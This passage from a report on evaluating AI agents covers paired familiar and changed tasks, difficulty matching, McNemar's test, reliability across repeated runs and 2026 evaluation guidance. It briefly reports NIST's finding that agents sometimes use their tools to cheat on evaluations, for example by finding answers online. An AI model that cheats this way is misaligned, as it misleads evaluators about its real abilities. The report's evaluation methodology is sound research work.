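The familiar version should be a new task of a common kind, not a published one. The agent must also be able to discover the change, for example by reading the refund policy.

Evaluators should then try the familiar version's solution on the changed version. If the goal or a rule has changed, the old solution should fail. If only a cue has changed, the old solution should still work, and the routine that the misleading cue suggests should fail.

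If only the changed version of a task is ambiguous, a drop in the score may come from the wording. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tasks that state everything the grader checks and on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

### Checking that both versions are equally hard

For tasks with a PDDL description, a classical planner can find the length of a shortest plan for each version and count the states it searches. If both versions need eight steps and a similar amount of search, they are roughly matched. For other tasks, evaluators can give each version to different people and compare their success rates and times. These people should be new to this kind of work, since experienced staff may have the same habits as the agent.

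Neither method guarantees that the versions are equally hard for a language model. NIST analyzed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

To control for this, evaluators could make the same kinds of change in an invented domain, where the original and changed versions are both unfamiliar. If the agent also does worse on the changed versions there, the changes probably make the tasks harder in themselves. If it does worse only in the familiar domain, it is more likely to be relying on a routine.

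### Impossible tasks and the record of actions

In some pairs, the changed version should have no solution, since agents often fail to recognise impossible goals. For small formal tasks, a planner can prove that no solution exists by searching every state the agent could reach. Each impossible task needs a solvable counterpart of similar size, to catch agents that simply give up. For the solvable tasks, Anthropic recommends keeping a reference solution that passes all the graders. It warns that if a strong model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

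Evaluators should check every action as well as the outcome. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that an agent may reach its goal after an illegal step, and a failed agent may have broken one precondition or never come near the goal. They sort failures on solvable tasks into five groups: unreadable output, an illegal action, a goal not reached, running out of calls, and wrongly declaring the task impossible. To detect replay, evaluators could also record whether the agent followed the old plan up to the step where that plan stopped working.

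This check should not require one particular route. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tools for complex tasks, because a model may find an unexpected but correct path. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result.

An agent that takes an unexpected path may also be cheating. NIST found that agents sometimes use their tools to cheat on evaluations, and built a program to search old transcripts for cheating. Without such a check, an agent that finds the answer to a changed task online would appear to have adapted to the change.

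Finally, evaluators should run both versions several times in the same harness, with the same tools and limits, and report these settings. GPT-6 Astra's game scores showed how much the harness can affect results. If the harness keeps notes between sessions, evaluators should reset them before each run, or the agent may learn from one version how to solve the other.

### Analyzing 100 pairs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 pairs once each, with these invented results:

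| | Changed version solved | Changed version failed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar version solved | 70 | 18 |
| Familiar version failed | 4 | 8 |

The agent solved 88 familiar versions and 74 changed ones. In 78 pairs, both versions had the same result, so these pairs do not favor either version. If the changes made no difference, each of the other 22 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4, in either direction, is

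p = 2 × (1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315) / 2²² ≈ 0.004.

The numbers in brackets count the ways that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 22 pairs could go against the majority.

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. A common approximation gives (18 − 4)²/22 ≈ 8.9, or p ≈ 0.003. The two methods can disagree in close cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two models that were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The approximation gave p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the exact test gave p = 0.054. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against approximations based on the normal distribution for fewer than a few hundred data points, so the exact test is the safer choice for 100 pairs.

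The estimated drop is 14 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from 5 to 23. Four pairs went the other way. If those four are noise, and chance is equally likely to flip a pair in either direction, then about four of the 18 are noise too.

Kotawala also gives a formula for the number of pairs a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop δ at the 5% significance level, it is

N ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²,

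where d is the share of pairs in which the two results differ. With d at 22%, detecting a 14-point drop takes about 80 pairs, a 10-point drop about 165 and a 5-point drop about 680. If a test with 100 pairs finds no significant difference, the agent may still have a weakness that matters to its users.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If 15 of the 18 failures involved the same approval rule, the evaluators would have found one weakness and counted it 15 times. They should use many different changes and report the results for each kind of change. Kotawala analyzed the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a large question-answering benchmark. Four of the nine gaps between neighboring models were too small to resolve when he treated the questions as independent. Grouping the questions by subject raised that number to six.

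If the pairs are independent, the result is good evidence that the changes lowered this agent's success rate in this harness. It does not establish that the agent was replaying plans, because the changed tasks may have been harder, or the agent may have planned but misread the new rule. Evaluators could help distinguish these explanations by counting how often, in the 18 trajectories, the agent followed the old plan into the step that no longer works.

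The result also doesn't show that the agent planned in the 70 pairs where it solved both versions, since it may have a routine that covers the change. But it does support a limited forecast. If 30% of a company's tasks differ from familiar ones in similar ways, the agent should solve about 84% of all the tasks (0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 74%).

### Why repeated runs differ

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, even when the task is unchanged. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with repeated runs on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

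The researchers first tested whether randomness was to blame. They made three smaller models always choose the most probable next token, and prevented server load from affecting the calculations. In a further condition, the model also wrote a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then received the same plan in every run. The prompt told it to follow this plan closely but adapt it to the screen when necessary. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved in all three runs:

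| Model | Ordinary | Randomness removed | Randomness removed and plan fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Using the same plan in every run had no consistent benefit. Compared with removing randomness alone, it helped Qwen, hardly affected OpenCUA and made UI-TARS worse. Results still varied between runs, probably because of small differences in how the computer behaved. A plan written from the first screenshot can be wrong, and repeating a wrong plan makes an agent fail more consistently.

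Stronger models had other sources of trouble. The next table again shows the share of tasks solved in all three runs:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Original instructions, cosmetic changes in two of the runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
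| The same, after one revision of the plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, so some of the apparent unreliability came from ambiguous tasks. The researchers consulted the scoring program when writing these instructions, which ordinary users cannot do.

Plans based on earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The researchers suspect this is because Claude often worked through code, and their program for comparing runs had trouble detecting the code's effects. The gains for GPT-5 and Kimi don't show whether such plans would help on changed tasks, because each plan came from earlier attempts at the same task. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) similarly cautions that when agents update their memory and weights as they work, their scores on tasks they have already seen may reflect memorization.

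### Consistency and adaptability

Consistency means getting the same result on the same task, while adaptability means still succeeding when the task changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of outcomes as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task the agent always fails therefore scores 1, the same as a task it always solves.

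Suppose the replaying agent from the start of this section always succeeds or always fails on any given task, while the planning agent has an 88% chance on every attempt. With many runs, they would score as follows:

| Measure | Replaying agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Familiar tasks solved in five runs out of five | 98% | 53% |
| Success on unfamiliar tasks, divided by success on familiar ones | 0.20 | 1.00 |

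For an office that exports the same report every week, the planning agent's inconsistency is a serious fault. The replaying agent's failures are also easier to manage. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by members of the same research group, notes that developers can address failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not failures that occur on different tasks each time. If the office can recognise unfamiliar tasks in advance, it can send them to a person and let the replaying agent do the rest.

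Planning can be consistent, since a classical planner can return the same plan every time and still respond to a new rule. But more capable language models are not always more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

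### What evaluators recommended in 2026

Official guidance increasingly favors testing agents under varied conditions. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises organizations to run agents many times on varied tasks, with small changes where needed. It also advises them to check the whole workflow, including whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order.

In January, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft covering language models and agents, and invited comments until the end of March. Researchers at Princeton University responded that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, along with tests that vary the wording, the data formats and the faults an agent encounters.

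In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published a guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends testing models under conditions close to real use and warns that they may score higher on material from their training. It leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents, including the study by Rabanser and colleagues.

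Most of the variations in that study, such as reworded requests, reordered data and changed date formats, leave the right plan unchanged. Most models handled the data and format changes well, but an agent that replays plans could do so too. The refund pair changes the right plan, because the agent has to stop and ask for approval where it used to issue the refund.
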